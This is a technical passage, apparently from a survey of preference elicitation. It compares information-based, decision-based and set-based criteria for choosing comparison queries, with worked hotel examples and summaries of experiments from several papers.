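A cautious alternative is to plan for the worst case. Mukherjee and colleagues assume limits on the size of θ and of the features, which keep p away from 0 and 1. They then replace the part of the information that depends on θ with a constant lower bound, which drops out of the optimization. The whole plan is ready before the first answer arrives, so it can go to many annotators at once, but it cannot target near-even choices. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive version, which was harder to implement and brought no benefit for two-option queries. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern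 utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) also builds its questions around a matrix that does not involve θ.

### From precision to bits

D-optimality is closely related to expected information gain. Suppose that the current belief about θ is Gaussian with covariance Σ, and write w for p(1 − p) at the mean of the belief. The inverse of the covariance measures precision, and an answer adds its Fisher information to it, so the new precision is Σ⁻¹ + w xxᵀ. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the log of the determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. Subtracting the new entropy from the old one, and using a standard identity for determinants, gives

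EIG(x) ≈ ½ log₂(1 + w xᵀΣx).

The quantity xᵀΣx is the variance, called s² in the discussion of BALD, of the utility difference between the two options. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course give the same expression without the ½, but omitting it doesn't change the ranking of queries. Choosing the comparison that most increases the determinant is therefore the same as maximizing this approximate EIG.

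The formula is fast, because it needs only a few multiplications per query, but it can give impossible answers. Take an even choice, so that w = 0.25. If s² = 4, the formula gives ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. If s² = 16, it gives ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits, though an answer with two possible values can never carry more than 1 bit. The exact EIG, computed from the entropies of the answer, shows how far off the formula is:

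| Variance of the utility difference, s² | Gaussian formula (bits) | Exact EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 0.81 |

The formula treats the answer as if the person had stated the utility difference as a number, with a random error of variance 1/w = 4. The information from such a number grows without limit as the prior uncertainty grows, whereas a choice between two options mostly reveals which one is better and little about by how much. The two cases are nearly the same when the belief is narrow, so the formula is accurate there, but it is inaccurate when the belief is wide, as it is before the first few questions.

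The formula can rank queries in the wrong order because it overestimates the information gain of some and underestimates that of others. Suppose query A has an expected utility difference of 0 and s² = 2, while query B has an expected difference of 4 and s² = 16. The formula gives 0.29 bits for A and 0.18 for B, so a system using it would ask A. The exact values are 0.22 and 0.40 bits, so it should ask B. The formula underestimates B because it computes w only at the mean of the belief, where the person would pick the first option 98% of the time and the answer would reveal little. But the belief is so wide that there is about one chance in six that the person prefers the second option, and the answer would help determine whether they do.

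A system can avoid the impossible values by using the entropies of the answer, as BALD does. The Gaussian formula is safest later in the questioning, once the uncertainty about each utility difference is small compared with the noise in the answers. A middle course is to keep the determinant but let the update depend on the person's answer. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) does this, picking the comparison with the highest expected increase in the log-determinant.

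### Do precise parameters give good predictions?

Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared D-optimality, E-optimality and random choice with a criterion of their own. In their model, a person's utility for an item has three parts: the item's general appeal, a match between the person's attributes and the item's, and random noise. The system chose which person to ask next, rather than which pair of items to show, and that person ranked every item. For their own criterion, they divided the difference in appeal between each pair of items by its standard error and tried to raise the smallest of these ratios, because a ranking depends on the order of the items and not on their exact values.

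In one simulation with 100 people, the items' general appeal varied widely and the answers contained little noise. E-optimality generally did best at recovering the common ranking, followed by the new criterion, random choice and D-optimality, but only a few of these differences were significant even at the 90% level. A second test used real sushi rankings, with the model fitted to 1,000 people and the fitted values treated as the truth. The new criterion was generally best at predicting individual tastes, while D- and E-optimality did about as well as random choice, but no difference was significant. No method predicted the common ranking well, perhaps because tastes in sushi are so personal. The study is weak evidence for any one criterion, but it shows that reducing uncertainty about all the parameters need not greatly improve the ranking someone wants.

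Mukherjee and colleagues found much larger gains for D-optimal design. Their method, Dope, computes a probability for each question in a pool and draws questions accordingly. At least one optimal plan uses no more than d(d + 1)/2 of the questions, where d is the number of parameters. With 36 parameters, that is at most 666 questions, however large the pool. On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, each with five answers to rank, Dope needed 150 rounds to reach the error that the best competing method reached in 500. On 2,000 two-answer questions from a dataset released by Anthropic, Dope needed 300 rounds, compared with 1,000 for the best competing method. These figures are averages over 100 runs. The researchers fitted a Plackett–Luce model to each dataset, simulated answers from it instead of asking people, and then learned with the same kind of model, so the results show how much a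 good plan reduces the number of rounds needed when the response model is right.

Zhao and Jun used people's recorded choices from the Anthropic data. D-optimal selection improved accuracy quickly at first but then made little further progress, while asking about the pairs predicted to be closest to a tie started slowly and caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute the D-optimal slowdown to the criterion not using the answers already collected. They also object to D- and G-optimality in principle, because both reduce uncertainty about a utility difference even when it is already clear which option is better.

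Zhao and Jun illustrate the objection with d unrelated comparisons. The utility difference is 1 in all but one, where it is a small number ε. A G-optimal rule keeps asking about all d in turn until it has settled the hardest, which takes on the order of d/ε² questions. Their rule drops each comparison once it is settled and needs about d + 1/ε². For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, the G-optimal rule needs 2,000 questions and theirs needs 120, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their goal is to get the direction of every preference right, however slight. A system that only has to make a good recommendation has less reason to ask 100 questions about a near-tie, because the person loses little if it picks the wrong side.

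Han and colleagues minimise a weighted version of the A-optimal trace, in which an error in θ counts only to the extent that it worsens the trained language model. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar weighting when other language models supply most of the labels. Some answers could reflect either what people prefer or the judge's bias, so the criterion subtracts the information lost in separating the two.

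Du and colleagues tested the criteria on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot responses, with 17 judge models. They measured regret, the loss from choosing responses by the learned reward instead of by a reference reward fitted to human votes. Regret, in thousandths, was 8.86 before the new labels, 4.88 after randomly chosen ones, 2.45 after D-optimal ones and 1.99 with their own criterion. Choosing the comparisons with the least predictable answers raised regret to 13.42, worse than collecting no new labels. Accuracy at predicting human votes was almost the same for D-optimal and random selection, at 58.19% and 58.22%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the benefit of D-optimal selection.

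It is unclear how much these methods help large language models in practice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of their own responses. Selecting prompts with uncertain responses, and then pairs with a large predicted gap in reward, gave no consistent gain over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. This selection rule does not use Fisher information, so the result isn't direct evidence against D-optimal design. But it suggests that when a model already produces varied and informative responses, a cleverer method may have little room to improve on random selection.

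## Value of information: how much an answer is expected to improve the decision

Entropy and Fisher information both measure how precisely θ is known, whether or not that precision affects the booking. The expected value of information (EVOI) instead measures how much a query's answer is expected to improve the decision. Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa popularized this kind of calculation in the 1960s, and Ronald Howard published a paper on information value theory in 1966.

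### The calculation

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines EVOI for preference queries in three steps.

1. Find the option with the highest expected value under the current belief P. Its value is EU*(P) = max Σ P(θ) u(x; θ), where the sum runs over θ and the maximum over the options x.
2. For each possible answer y, update the belief to P_y and find the best option again. Average the results, weighted by the chance of each answer: PEU(q) = Σ P(y | q) EU*(P_y). PEU stands for posterior expected utility.
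3. Subtract: EVOI(q) = PEU(q) − EU*(P).

Without asking any questions, the hotel assistant books the quiet hotel, a, which has an expected value of 8. Suppose it asks "a or b?" first. If the guest says "a", which happens 74% of the time, the assistant still books the quiet hotel, whose expected value rises to 9.73. If the guest says "b", it books the nightlife hotel, which then has an expected value of 6.92. The expected value with the question is 0.74 × 9.73 + 0.26 × 6.92 = 9, so the EVOI is 9 − 8 = 1.

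| Query | Best booking if the guest names the first option | Best booking if the guest names the second | Average value | EVOI | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a, worth 9.73 | b, worth 6.92 | 9 | 1 | 0.358 |
| c or d | a, worth 8 | a, worth 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.425 |
| e or f | a, worth 8 | a, worth 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

EVOI therefore picks "a or b?", where EIG picked "c or d?".

All of the gain from asking "a or b?" comes from the guests who answer "b", because an answer that leaves the booking unchanged adds nothing to EVOI. After a "b" answer, the quiet hotel is worth only 3.08, so switching to the nightlife hotel gains 3.85 points. The probability of that answer is 0.26, so the EVOI is 0.26 × 3.85 ≈ 1 point.

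EVOI is never negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* state as a basic theorem that if an observation is free and might change the decision, waiting for it is strictly better than deciding now.

A question is worth less when the guest's answers are less reliable. An assistant that knew the guest's type would always book a hotel worth 10, so no question can gain more than 2 points. If the guest names the wrong hotel with probability β, the EVOI of "a or b?" is 2 − 10β, which reaches zero at β = 0.2. At that error rate, the question still has an EIG of 0.18 bits, but mistaken "b" answers are as common as genuine ones, so the assistant has no reason to switch.

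Since EVOI has the same units as the options' values, a designer can weigh it directly against the burden of asking. If each question annoys the guest by the equivalent of half a point, the assistant should ask "a or b?" and skip the others. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* uses this reasoning to argue that a system can safely leave some preferences unknown, either because they concern outcomes that cannot occur in the situation at hand or because learning them would improve the decision by less than the burden of asking.

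### Questions about prenatal testing

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) used EVOI to choose questions about a person's utilities. In its prenatal testing example, a pregnant woman can have one of two tests for Down's syndrome or neither, and both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. The best choice depends heavily on how she feels about each outcome, but clinicians often applied one utility function to everybody and so recommended testing to all women over 35.

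The model has 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. Each question offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The woman's answer shows whether her utility for the certain outcome is above or below p, on a scale where the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the standard method, an interviewer varies p until her choice changes, then moves on to the next outcome. Chajewska and colleagues instead let the system choose the outcome and p with the highest EVOI for each question.

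Although p can take infinitely many values, the system has to check only a few. If the utilities of the other outcomes are independent of this one, the expected utility of any plan (which test to have, and what to do after each result) is a linear function of this utility. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the best p is always a value at which two plans have equal expected utility. The number of values to check grows only linearly with the size of the decision tree.

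The system stops asking questions once the expected loss falls below a threshold. The expected loss is the average amount by which the recommended plan falls short of the plan the woman would choose if she knew her utilities exactly. Chajewska and colleagues used utilities that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women, fitting the prior to four-fifths of the data and testing the system on the rest. On average, it asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser of two thresholds, depending on the mother's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter one. The average loss after the last question was 0.01 to 0.04 with the looser threshold and 0.001 to 0.015 with the stricter one, though for one woman the looser threshold left a loss of 0.28.

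The questions were also easy. People answer questions about such gambles least reliably when p is near their indifference point, and the system's first question was on average 0.41 away from that point. Easy questions mattered because the system treated every answer as certain, so one mistake would have permanently ruled out the woman's true utilities.

### When one query is better for every decision

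Some pairs of queries, unlike those in the hotel example, have the same ranking for every decision. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that query A is at least as valuable as query B for every possible decision exactly when B is a "garbling" of A. This means that someone who had only the answer to A could imitate the answer to B by adding random noise, without knowing θ.

For example, suppose one guest answers "a or b?" wrongly 10% of the time and another 20% of the time. Randomly flipping one in eight of the first guest's answers gives them the second guest's error rate, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.2. The more reliable answer is therefore worth at least as much to any assistant with any list of hotels. A full ranking of four options is likewise worth at least as much as a choice of the favourite, provided that the person is equally reliable in both, because the ranking includes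 the favourite. EIG always agrees with Blackwell's ordering, since adding noise to an answer can't increase the information in it.

Most pairs of queries, including the two hotel questions, have no such ordering. If a and b are full, the best remaining rooms are c and d, each worth 3. Then "c or d?" has an EVOI of 0.64 and "a or b?" has an EVOI of 0. Each question has the higher EVOI for one list of hotels, so by Blackwell's theorem neither is a garbling of the other.

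### What each measure leaves out

Expected information gain (EIG) suits a system whose options may change, for example because hotels fill up. Calculating the expected value of information (EVOI) requires knowing the options in advance, but EVOI assigns no value to asking about pools when the answer would not affect the booking.

EVOI also requires utility scores to be comparable across guest types. It adds up value across types, so a score of 10 for a nightlife guest must mean as much as a score of 10 for a quiet one. If the nightlife guest's scores were half as large, the EVOI of "a or b?" would fall from 1 to 0.1. Under the constant-error model, the EIG would stay at 0.358 bits because the guest would give the same answers. A designer who has no good grounds for comparing one person's points with another's should be cautious about using EVOI.

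The more serious problem is that EVOI counts only the value of the next answer. Suppose the guest answers "a" to "a or b?". There is still a 2.7% chance that the guest prefers nightlife, so the expected loss is 0.27 points. If the assistant repeats the question and hears "b", the two answers cancel, and the quiet hotel is still the best booking. The repeated question therefore has an EVOI of zero, as do the other two. Yet two more "b" answers in a row would justify switching hotels, and the chance to hear them is worth 0.12 points. EVOI leaves out this value, and because every question scores zero, it gives the assistant no basis for choosing among them. Chajewska and colleagues accept this limitation because computing the value of every possible sequence of questions is intractable.

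EIG never gets stuck in this way, but after the answer "a" it sends the assistant off to ask about pools and gyms.

### Information about the part that matters

A designer can keep the entropy calculation and change what it measures. Let z be any quantity that θ determines, such as the best option for this person. The information gain about z is

EIG_z(q) = H(z) − Σ P(y | q) H(z | y, q).

The expected information gain about the best decision can never exceed the ordinary EIG. For the hotel guest, let z be the best booking, which is a for both quiet types and b for the nightlife type. "a or b?" gives 0.358 bits about z, the same as its ordinary EIG, and "c or d?" gives none. After the answer "a", asking "a or b?" again still gives 0.065 bits, so the assistant keeps asking about what could change its booking even though the EVOI is zero.

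This measure ignores how much better one option is than another. An assistant may ask several questions to find out which of two hotels is better, even if they differ by only a hundredth of a point for every guest. The measure can also take a lot of computation, because the system has to find the best option separately for every θ it considers. This is easy with six hotels but hard when each option is a robot's complete movement plan.

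Other choices of z suit other tasks. If the system must predict a person's choices, z can be their answers to likely future questions. In robotics, the behaviour that a reward function produces is usually what matters, and many reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, found that many different sets of weights for a simulated self-driving car led to much the same drive. They sampled 3,000 random sets and measured how far each was from a given user's weights. These distances were spread evenly, but the costs of the resulting drives clustered around a few values.

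Their query rule compares drives instead of weights. For two candidate sets of weights, w and w′, it finds the best drive under each and calculates how bad it would be to carry out that drive if the person's true weights were the other set. It adds the two results, multiplies the sum by the current probabilities of w and w′, and shows the person the pair of drives with the highest score. The person therefore chooses between two drives that could each plausibly be the best, where carrying out the wrong one would be a serious mistake.

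Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with the EIG method of Bıyık and colleagues, using simulated users who answered ten questions each. On the basic driving task, EIG estimated the users' weights more accurately, but the two methods produced about equally good drives. On a driving task with more features to learn, EIG made little progress after the sixth question and ended with a median excess cost of about 5%, while the regret rule had almost reached the best drive in three-quarters of the trials by the eighth. On the third task, a mobile robot with 19 weights, the regret rule found the best path in nearly every trial after five questions, although its estimates of the weights were as poor as EIG's. Simulated users also answered the regret rule's driving questions correctly more often, with 94% correct on the basic task against 84% for EIG.

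Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, cite this as evidence that information about parameters can be the wrong aim. That is fair for two of the three tasks. They object, however, that the regret rule has to find the best behaviour for any reward function it considers, which is often impractical. Their alternative lets the designer supply a function f(θ, θ′) that says how well two reward functions agree for the purpose at hand. The score of a query is the expected agreement between two reward functions drawn from the belief after the answer:

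score(q) = Σ E[ P(y | θ, q) P(y | θ′, q) f(θ, θ′) ] / P(y | q).

The sum runs over the answers, and the average is over independent draws of θ and θ′ from the current belief. The system therefore needs one set of samples per round, instead of a new set for every answer to every query.

For the hotel, let f be minus the points lost when the assistant books for θ′ and the guest is really θ. It is 0 when both are quiet types and −10 when only one is a nightlife type. Before any question, two random draws differ in type 32% of the time, so the expected agreement is −3.2. Asking "c or d?" leaves it at −3.2, while asking "a or b?" raises it to −1.5. After the answer "a", asking "a or b?" again still raises it, from −0.53 to −0.44. Ellis and colleagues also show that ordinary EIG is the special case where f is the log of the posterior probability of θ.

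The experiments used three versions of f. One measures whether two reward functions predict the same choices, and another measures whether they give similar probabilities to a set of behaviours. The third uses EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores changes with no effect on the best policy. In every experiment, the system learned in one setting and was tested in another. In one, it learned where a patient wanted a spoon by asking about one model of robot arm, then applied the result to a different model. In another, it learned what counts as good writing from comments on a veterinary forum, then judged comments on a philosophy forum. The new scores did better than EIG in every experiment, again with simulated answers.

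The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method because two of the versions of f use examples from the setting where the system will work, which EIG cannot access. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from those examples and not from the choice of score. Matching f to the goal also didn't always give the best result. On the forum task, the version that predicts choices did better than the version based on similar probabilities, even on the measure that the second version was meant to improve.

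### Exact formulas for comparisons

EVOI has been slow to compute when the options are a continuous range, such as the settings of a machine, and the belief is a Gaussian process. For each query, the system must compute the belief after each possible answer and then search all the options again for the best one. Researchers who optimize expensive experiments call this version of EVOI the knowledge gradient. After a comparison, the belief is no longer Gaussian, and earlier methods avoided this problem by assuming that the person never makes mistakes.

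Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, found an exact formula. Under the probit model, the answer "u" to a comparison of u and v means that g + ε > 0, where g = f(u) − f(v) and ε is the person's random error. The value f(x) of any option and the sum g + ε are jointly normal, and statisticians already had a formula for the mean of one normal variable given that a related one is positive. If m(x) is the expected value of x before the question, and g has mean μ and variance s², then after the answer "u" the expected value is

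m(x) + [φ(τ) / Φ(τ)] × Cov[f(x), g] / √(s² + 1), where τ = μ / √(s² + 1).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and f is scaled so that ε has variance 1. Options that resemble u and not v go up in value, and options that resemble v go down. The EVOI is the average, over the two answers, of the highest expected value after each answer, minus the highest value of m(x). This is easier to compute for a comparison than for a numerical rating, which has infinitely many possible values to average over.

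The options in the discussion of BALD each have a variance of 1 before any answers. If two options are unrelated, s² = 2 and the covariance of f(u) with g is 1, so an answer raises the expected value of whichever option wins from 0 to 0.46. If they are nearly identical, the increase is only 0.07.

Wu and Gardner tested the formula on six standard mathematical functions with two to seven inputs, using simulated answers. When few answers were wrong, it found better options than all the competing methods on every function but one. It also did well when 30% of the comparisons among the best options came out wrong. In one case study with error-free answers, the earlier method that assumes perfect answers did slightly better. The exact formula allowed for noise that did not exist, so it avoided comparing options that were close together, while the earlier method concentrated on pairs near the predicted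 best. The formula is exact only for the look-ahead, since the belief it starts from is still a Gaussian approximation.

Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, use the formula to decide whether to ask a question or run a test. An engineer looking for the best design can run a costly test or ask an expert which of two designs looks better. Both give information about the same performance function, so the system computes the EVOI of the best test and of the best comparison, divides each by its cost, and chooses the option with the higher ratio. Dividing by cost suits a fixed budget because it maximizes the expected gain per unit spent, whereas subtracting the cost can favour an expensive test with a poor return.

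In simulations where a test cost five times as much as a comparison, the system spent 95% of the first quarter of its budget on comparisons and 4% of the last quarter. Comparisons quickly narrow the search, but they say little about exact values, so systems limited to them stopped improving. On a function with six inputs, the share of the budget going to comparisons rose with the price of a test:

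| Cost of a test relative to a comparison | Share of the budget spent on comparisons |
|---|---|
| Half | 0% |
| Equal | 3% |
| 5 times | 30% |
| 20 times | 41% |

The combined system matched or beat every method that used only tests or only comparisons whenever the overall goal was a weighted sum of the measurements. When the goal depended on the worse of two measurements, a method that used only tests overtook the combined system by the end on one of two problems.

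Haltia and colleagues also made the simulated expert less reliable. When the expert was very noisy, the system largely stopped requesting comparisons and did well. At a moderate level of noise, its results dipped because each comparison still had a positive EVOI in the middle of the run, so the system kept requesting them. The model also treats every disagreement between the expert and the tests as random error. A real expert may hold a consistent but mistaken idea of what makes a design good, and asking that expert more questions would make the system more confident in the same mistake.

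## Choice sets: when the best question is also the best offer

In the hotel example, the assistant asks a question and then makes the booking itself. An online shop usually shows a few products, and the customer buys one or keeps looking, so the customer's choice also answers the question "which of these do you prefer?" In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) showed that, for a single question, there is largely no conflict between showing the products most likely to please the customer and showing those that reveal the most about the customer's preferences. This result requires the shop to measure information by its value for the decision (EVOI).

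### What an offer is worth

Suppose the system offers a set S of k options and the person takes one. The expected utility of selection (EUS) is the average value of what they take:

EUS(S) = Σ P(θ) Σ P(x | θ, S) u(x; θ).

The outer sum runs over θ, the inner one over the options x in S, and P(x | θ, S) is the response model. If the person never makes mistakes, the inner sum is the value of their favourite option in S.

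When the same set serves as a query, its value is PEU(S), the posterior expected utility from the EVOI calculation. PEU is never lower than EUS, because the system can always recommend the option the person just picked.

Many shops fill a shortlist with the k products that have the highest individual expected values. For the hotel guest, these are the quiet hotel a (worth 8) and one of the plain hotels, say c (worth 3). If guests pick the wrong option 10% of the time, this pair has an EUS of 7.98, slightly less than the value of booking a outright. The pair {a, b} has an EUS of 9, although the nightlife hotel b has an expected value of only 2. Hotel c mostly duplicates what a offers quiet guests, while b gives nightlife guests somewhere they want to stay. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that the usual shortlist would be the best one if people picked from it at random.

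### Why the best offer is also a best query

Assume for now that people answer without error. Take any set S = {x₁, …, x_k}. For each xᵢ, suppose the person picks it from S, update the belief, and replace xᵢ with the option in the catalogue that now has the highest expected value. Call the resulting set T(S).

The key inequality is

EUS(T(S)) ≥ PEU(S).

PEU(S) is the average value people get when they name their favourite in S and the system gives them its replacement. If the same people instead choose freely from T(S), nobody ends up worse off, because each of them can still take that replacement and will take something else only if they like it more.

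Let S* be the set of k options with the highest EUS. For any other set S of that size,

PEU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ PEU(S*).

The middle inequality holds because no set has a higher EUS than S*, and the last one because PEU is never lower than EUS. So no query of size k has a higher PEU than S*, and therefore none has a higher EVOI. Putting S* itself in place of S makes the two ends of the chain equal, so S* is worth exactly as much as an offer as it is as a query. (T(S) may contain the same option twice. This does no harm when people choose without error, because the system can fill the gap with any other option without lowering the EUS.)

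The same steps work for the hotels with a 10% error rate:

| Pair S | EUS(S) | PEU(S) | T(S) | EUS(T(S)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 9 | 9 | a, b | 9 |
| a, c | 7.98 | 9 | a, b | 9 |
| c, d | 3.64 | 8 | a, a | 8 |
| e, f | 1 | 8 | a, a | 8 |

The pair {a, b} maps to itself and scores 9 by both measures. The pair {c, d} maps to {a, a}, because the assistant books the quiet hotel whichever plain hotel the guest prefers. The query "a or c?" is as good as "a or b?", since each type of guest is as likely to name a in one as in the other, but {a, c} is a worse offer than {a, b}. So the best offer is always a best query, but the converse is not always true.

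A shop therefore gains nothing by asking about imaginary products, because T replaces any option that is not for sale with a real one, and the new query is at least as good. The customer can also stop at any point and buy from the set on display, so the shop does not need a separate questioning phase.

The result holds for EVOI but not for EIG. The query "c or d?" has the highest EIG of the hotel queries but is a poor offer, so a system that maximizes EIG still has to choose between learning more about the guest's preferences and offering hotels the guest would like. The proof also assumes the query is the last one before the decision.

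Viappiani and Boutilier prove a corresponding theorem for systems that use no probabilities and try to limit the worst-case shortfall. In their example with five options, the safest single recommendation could fall short of the person's favourite by as much as 0.5. The safest pair, which did not include that option, could fall short by at most 0.07. That pair was also the query that left the smallest worst-case shortfall after the person answered.

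### What survives when people make mistakes

The result still holds exactly under the constant-error model. People choosing from T(S) are now most likely, rather than certain, to pick their favourite in it, but that favourite is at least as good as the replacement the system would have given them, so the key inequality still holds.

The theorem now compares sets of at most k options, because an extra option gives people another chance to pick wrongly. Suppose the hotel guest has already answered "a" to "a or b?". Booking the quiet hotel is now worth 9.73, but offering both hotels is worth only 9, since one guest in ten would take the wrong one. The best offer of at most two options is therefore the quiet hotel alone. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, add that the original version, with exactly k options, also holds if a set may show the same option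 twice.

Logit responses break the exact equivalence, because the chance of a mistake depends on the options. The replacements in T(S) may be closer in value than the original options, so people may choose less reliably among them. The loss from these mistakes is limited, however. If two options differ in utility by z, the person loses z whenever they pick the worse one, so the expected loss is

z / (1 + exp(γz)).

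When z is small, mistakes are common but cost little, and when z is large they are costly but rare. The loss is greatest at z ≈ 1.28/γ, where the person errs 22% of the time and loses about 0.28/γ on average. For k options the maximum is

Δ_k = W((k − 1)/e) / γ,

where W is the Lambert function: W(v) is the number w for which w × exp(w) = v. This gives 0.46/γ for three options and 1.10/γ for ten. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the set with the highest EUS, when used as a query, has a PEU within Δ_k of the best possible.

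They compared the actual loss with this bound for every pair of flats in a database of 187 student rentals. With γ = 10, the average loss was 0.009 and the bound was 0.028.

The bound is an absolute amount, so it means little when even the best query has a low EVOI. In another of their examples, five options have utilities between 0 and 1. With γ = 10, the best offer is also a best query, with an EVOI of 0.112. With γ = 1, people answer almost at random, and the best query has an EVOI of 0.020. The best offer, used as a query, has an EVOI of 0.005, only a quarter as much, even though the difference of 0.015 is far below the bound of 0.28.

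### Building a good set quickly

The theorem saves computing time because EUS involves only the options in the set, with no new search of the catalogue after each possible answer. For a catalogue of n options, this makes the search for the best set about n times faster. The search is still slow, because the number of possible sets of k options grows as n to the power k. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) report that an exhaustive search of a 506-house catalogue took two weeks with EVOI and two days with EUS.

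A greedy method builds the set one option at a time, always adding the one that raises the EUS most. It works fairly well because EUS has diminishing returns (submodularity). An extra option helps a person only by as much as it beats their current favourite in the set, and the larger the set, the harder that favourite is to beat. Diminishing returns as answers accumulate is a separate property, adaptive submodularity. When people choose without error, a greedy set of k options is guaranteed at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the best possible EUS. This bound is 75% for pairs and never falls below 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

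In an example that Viappiani and Boutilier take from earlier work, a shop sells four laptops. One is fast with a poor battery, one is slow with an excellent battery, and two are moderate. Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are travellers who care only about the battery. The moderate laptops have the highest expected value, 0.55, so the greedy method starts with one of them and ends with a pair worth 0.8. The best pair, the fast laptop and the slow one, is worth 1.0.

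The guaranteed percentage applies to the total value of the offer, including what the system could achieve without asking anything, so it does not ensure any particular share of the EVOI. If hotel guests never made mistakes, {a, b} would be worth 10, and 75% of that is 7.5, but the assistant can get 8 by booking the quiet hotel straight away. With a constant error rate, larger sets can be worse, and the known guarantee falls to 1/e, about 37%, for a randomized version of the method.

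Query iteration is faster still. It applies T repeatedly to a starting set until the EUS stops rising. When people choose without error, or with a constant error rate, each step leaves the set at least as good both as an offer and as a query. From {a, c}, it reaches {a, b} in one step, but from {c, d} it reaches {a, a} and stays there, with an EVOI of zero. To avoid this, Viappiani and Boutilier start with the option that has the highest expected value, then draw random values of θ from the belief and add the favourite option under each. When people choose without error, query iteration from such a start always ends with a useful query.

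Choosing a set of three from the 187 rentals took 98 seconds with an exhaustive search by EUS, 0.07 seconds with the greedy method and 0.01 seconds with query iteration. In simulations where people chose between pairs without error, the greedy method found the best flat in roughly 10 to 15 questions, almost as quickly as the exhaustive search. Query iteration needed somewhat more questions.

With logit errors the ranking was less clear. On the rentals, with sets of three, the greedy method needed about five questions at γ = 20, against eight for query iteration, and about twelve at γ = 5, against ten. On the 506 houses at the higher noise level, the greedy method got stuck on a second-rate house in a few runs, while query iteration did well. These results are averages over about 20 to 30 simulated users, and at least in the tests without errors the system started with the correct prior.

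### Catalogues with a million items

Query iteration still has to check every item in the catalogue at each step. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, by Ivan Vendrov and colleagues, avoids most of this work by searching over invented items. The method describes each item by a list of numbers, which can take any values during the search. It repeatedly adjusts these numbers in the direction that raises the score, then applies T once to turn the invented items into real ones.

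Their fastest version uses the equivalence to treat the items in the question and the items recommended afterwards as the same set, so it maximizes EUS instead of EVOI. A slower version keeps the two sets separate and alternates between improving each one.

With a million books, sets of five and 500 sampled users, the faster version took 1 second per query, the slower one 3 seconds and the greedy method 18 seconds. The greedy method was quicker than both on smaller problems. Vendrov and colleagues found that the starting point strongly affected the results. With one type of start, the first question about books had an EVOI of 0.076, compared with 0.089 for the other methods, but starting from the favourite books of randomly drawn users made the new methods competitive.

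In the test with film ratings, several methods needed six comparisons to reduce the average loss to a tenth of its initial value. One of them, an exhaustive search for the pair with the highest EVOI, took more than a day to run. Asking about the favourites of two randomly drawn users needed five comparisons. The exhaustive search did best on the first two questions and then lost its lead, which Vendrov and colleagues attribute to the fact that it ignores later questions.

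People often find it hard to compare whole items, such as two films they have not seen. Vendrov and colleagues therefore also consider partial comparisons, such as "comedy or drama?", in which the person assumes everything else is equal. A shop cannot sell "a comedy", so such a question is not also an offer, and the program has to calculate its EVOI in full.

### Searching for the best option through comparisons

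The equivalence has become a standard tool in preferential Bayesian optimization, which searches for a person's favourite among a continuous range of options by asking only for comparisons. If the belief about the reward function f is a Gaussian process, the EUS of a pair has an exact formula when people choose without error:

EUS(u, v) = m(u) Φ(d/s) + m(v) Φ(−d/s) + s φ(d/s).

Here m(u) and m(v) are the expected values of the two options, d is their difference, and s is the standard deviation of f(u) − f(v). The EUS is higher for pairs whose options are good and different from each other. For the two unrelated options from the discussion of BALD, d = 0 and s² = 2, so the EUS is 0.56. For the nearly identical options, s² = 0.2 and the EUS is 0.18. Because every option starts with an expected value of 0, these figures are also the EVOIs for a person who never errs. With probit errors, Wu and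 Gardner's exact formula gives 0.46 and 0.07, so ignoring errors overstates the value of near-identical pairs most.

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, use this score when each option is expensive to test. For example, an engineer might measure a car's weight and its safety in several kinds of crash but be unable to say how to trade them off. Their system alternates between running tests and asking the engineer to compare possible results. These can include results that no test has produced yet, so the engineer doesn't have to wait for the next test. Under probit responses with error σ, the pair with the highest EUS, calculated as if answers had no errors, has an EVOI at most 0.43σ below the best that any pair could achieve with a person who never errs.

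In the experiments, simulated engineers picked the worse result 10% of the time. Choosing questions by EUS did at least as well as the alternatives on all the test problems when the questions covered only results that some design could plausibly achieve. BALD, restricted in the same way, came close. Using EUS to choose from a wider range of results led to too many questions about unachievable ones. Spreading the questions over several rounds of testing was only marginally better than asking them all after the first round.

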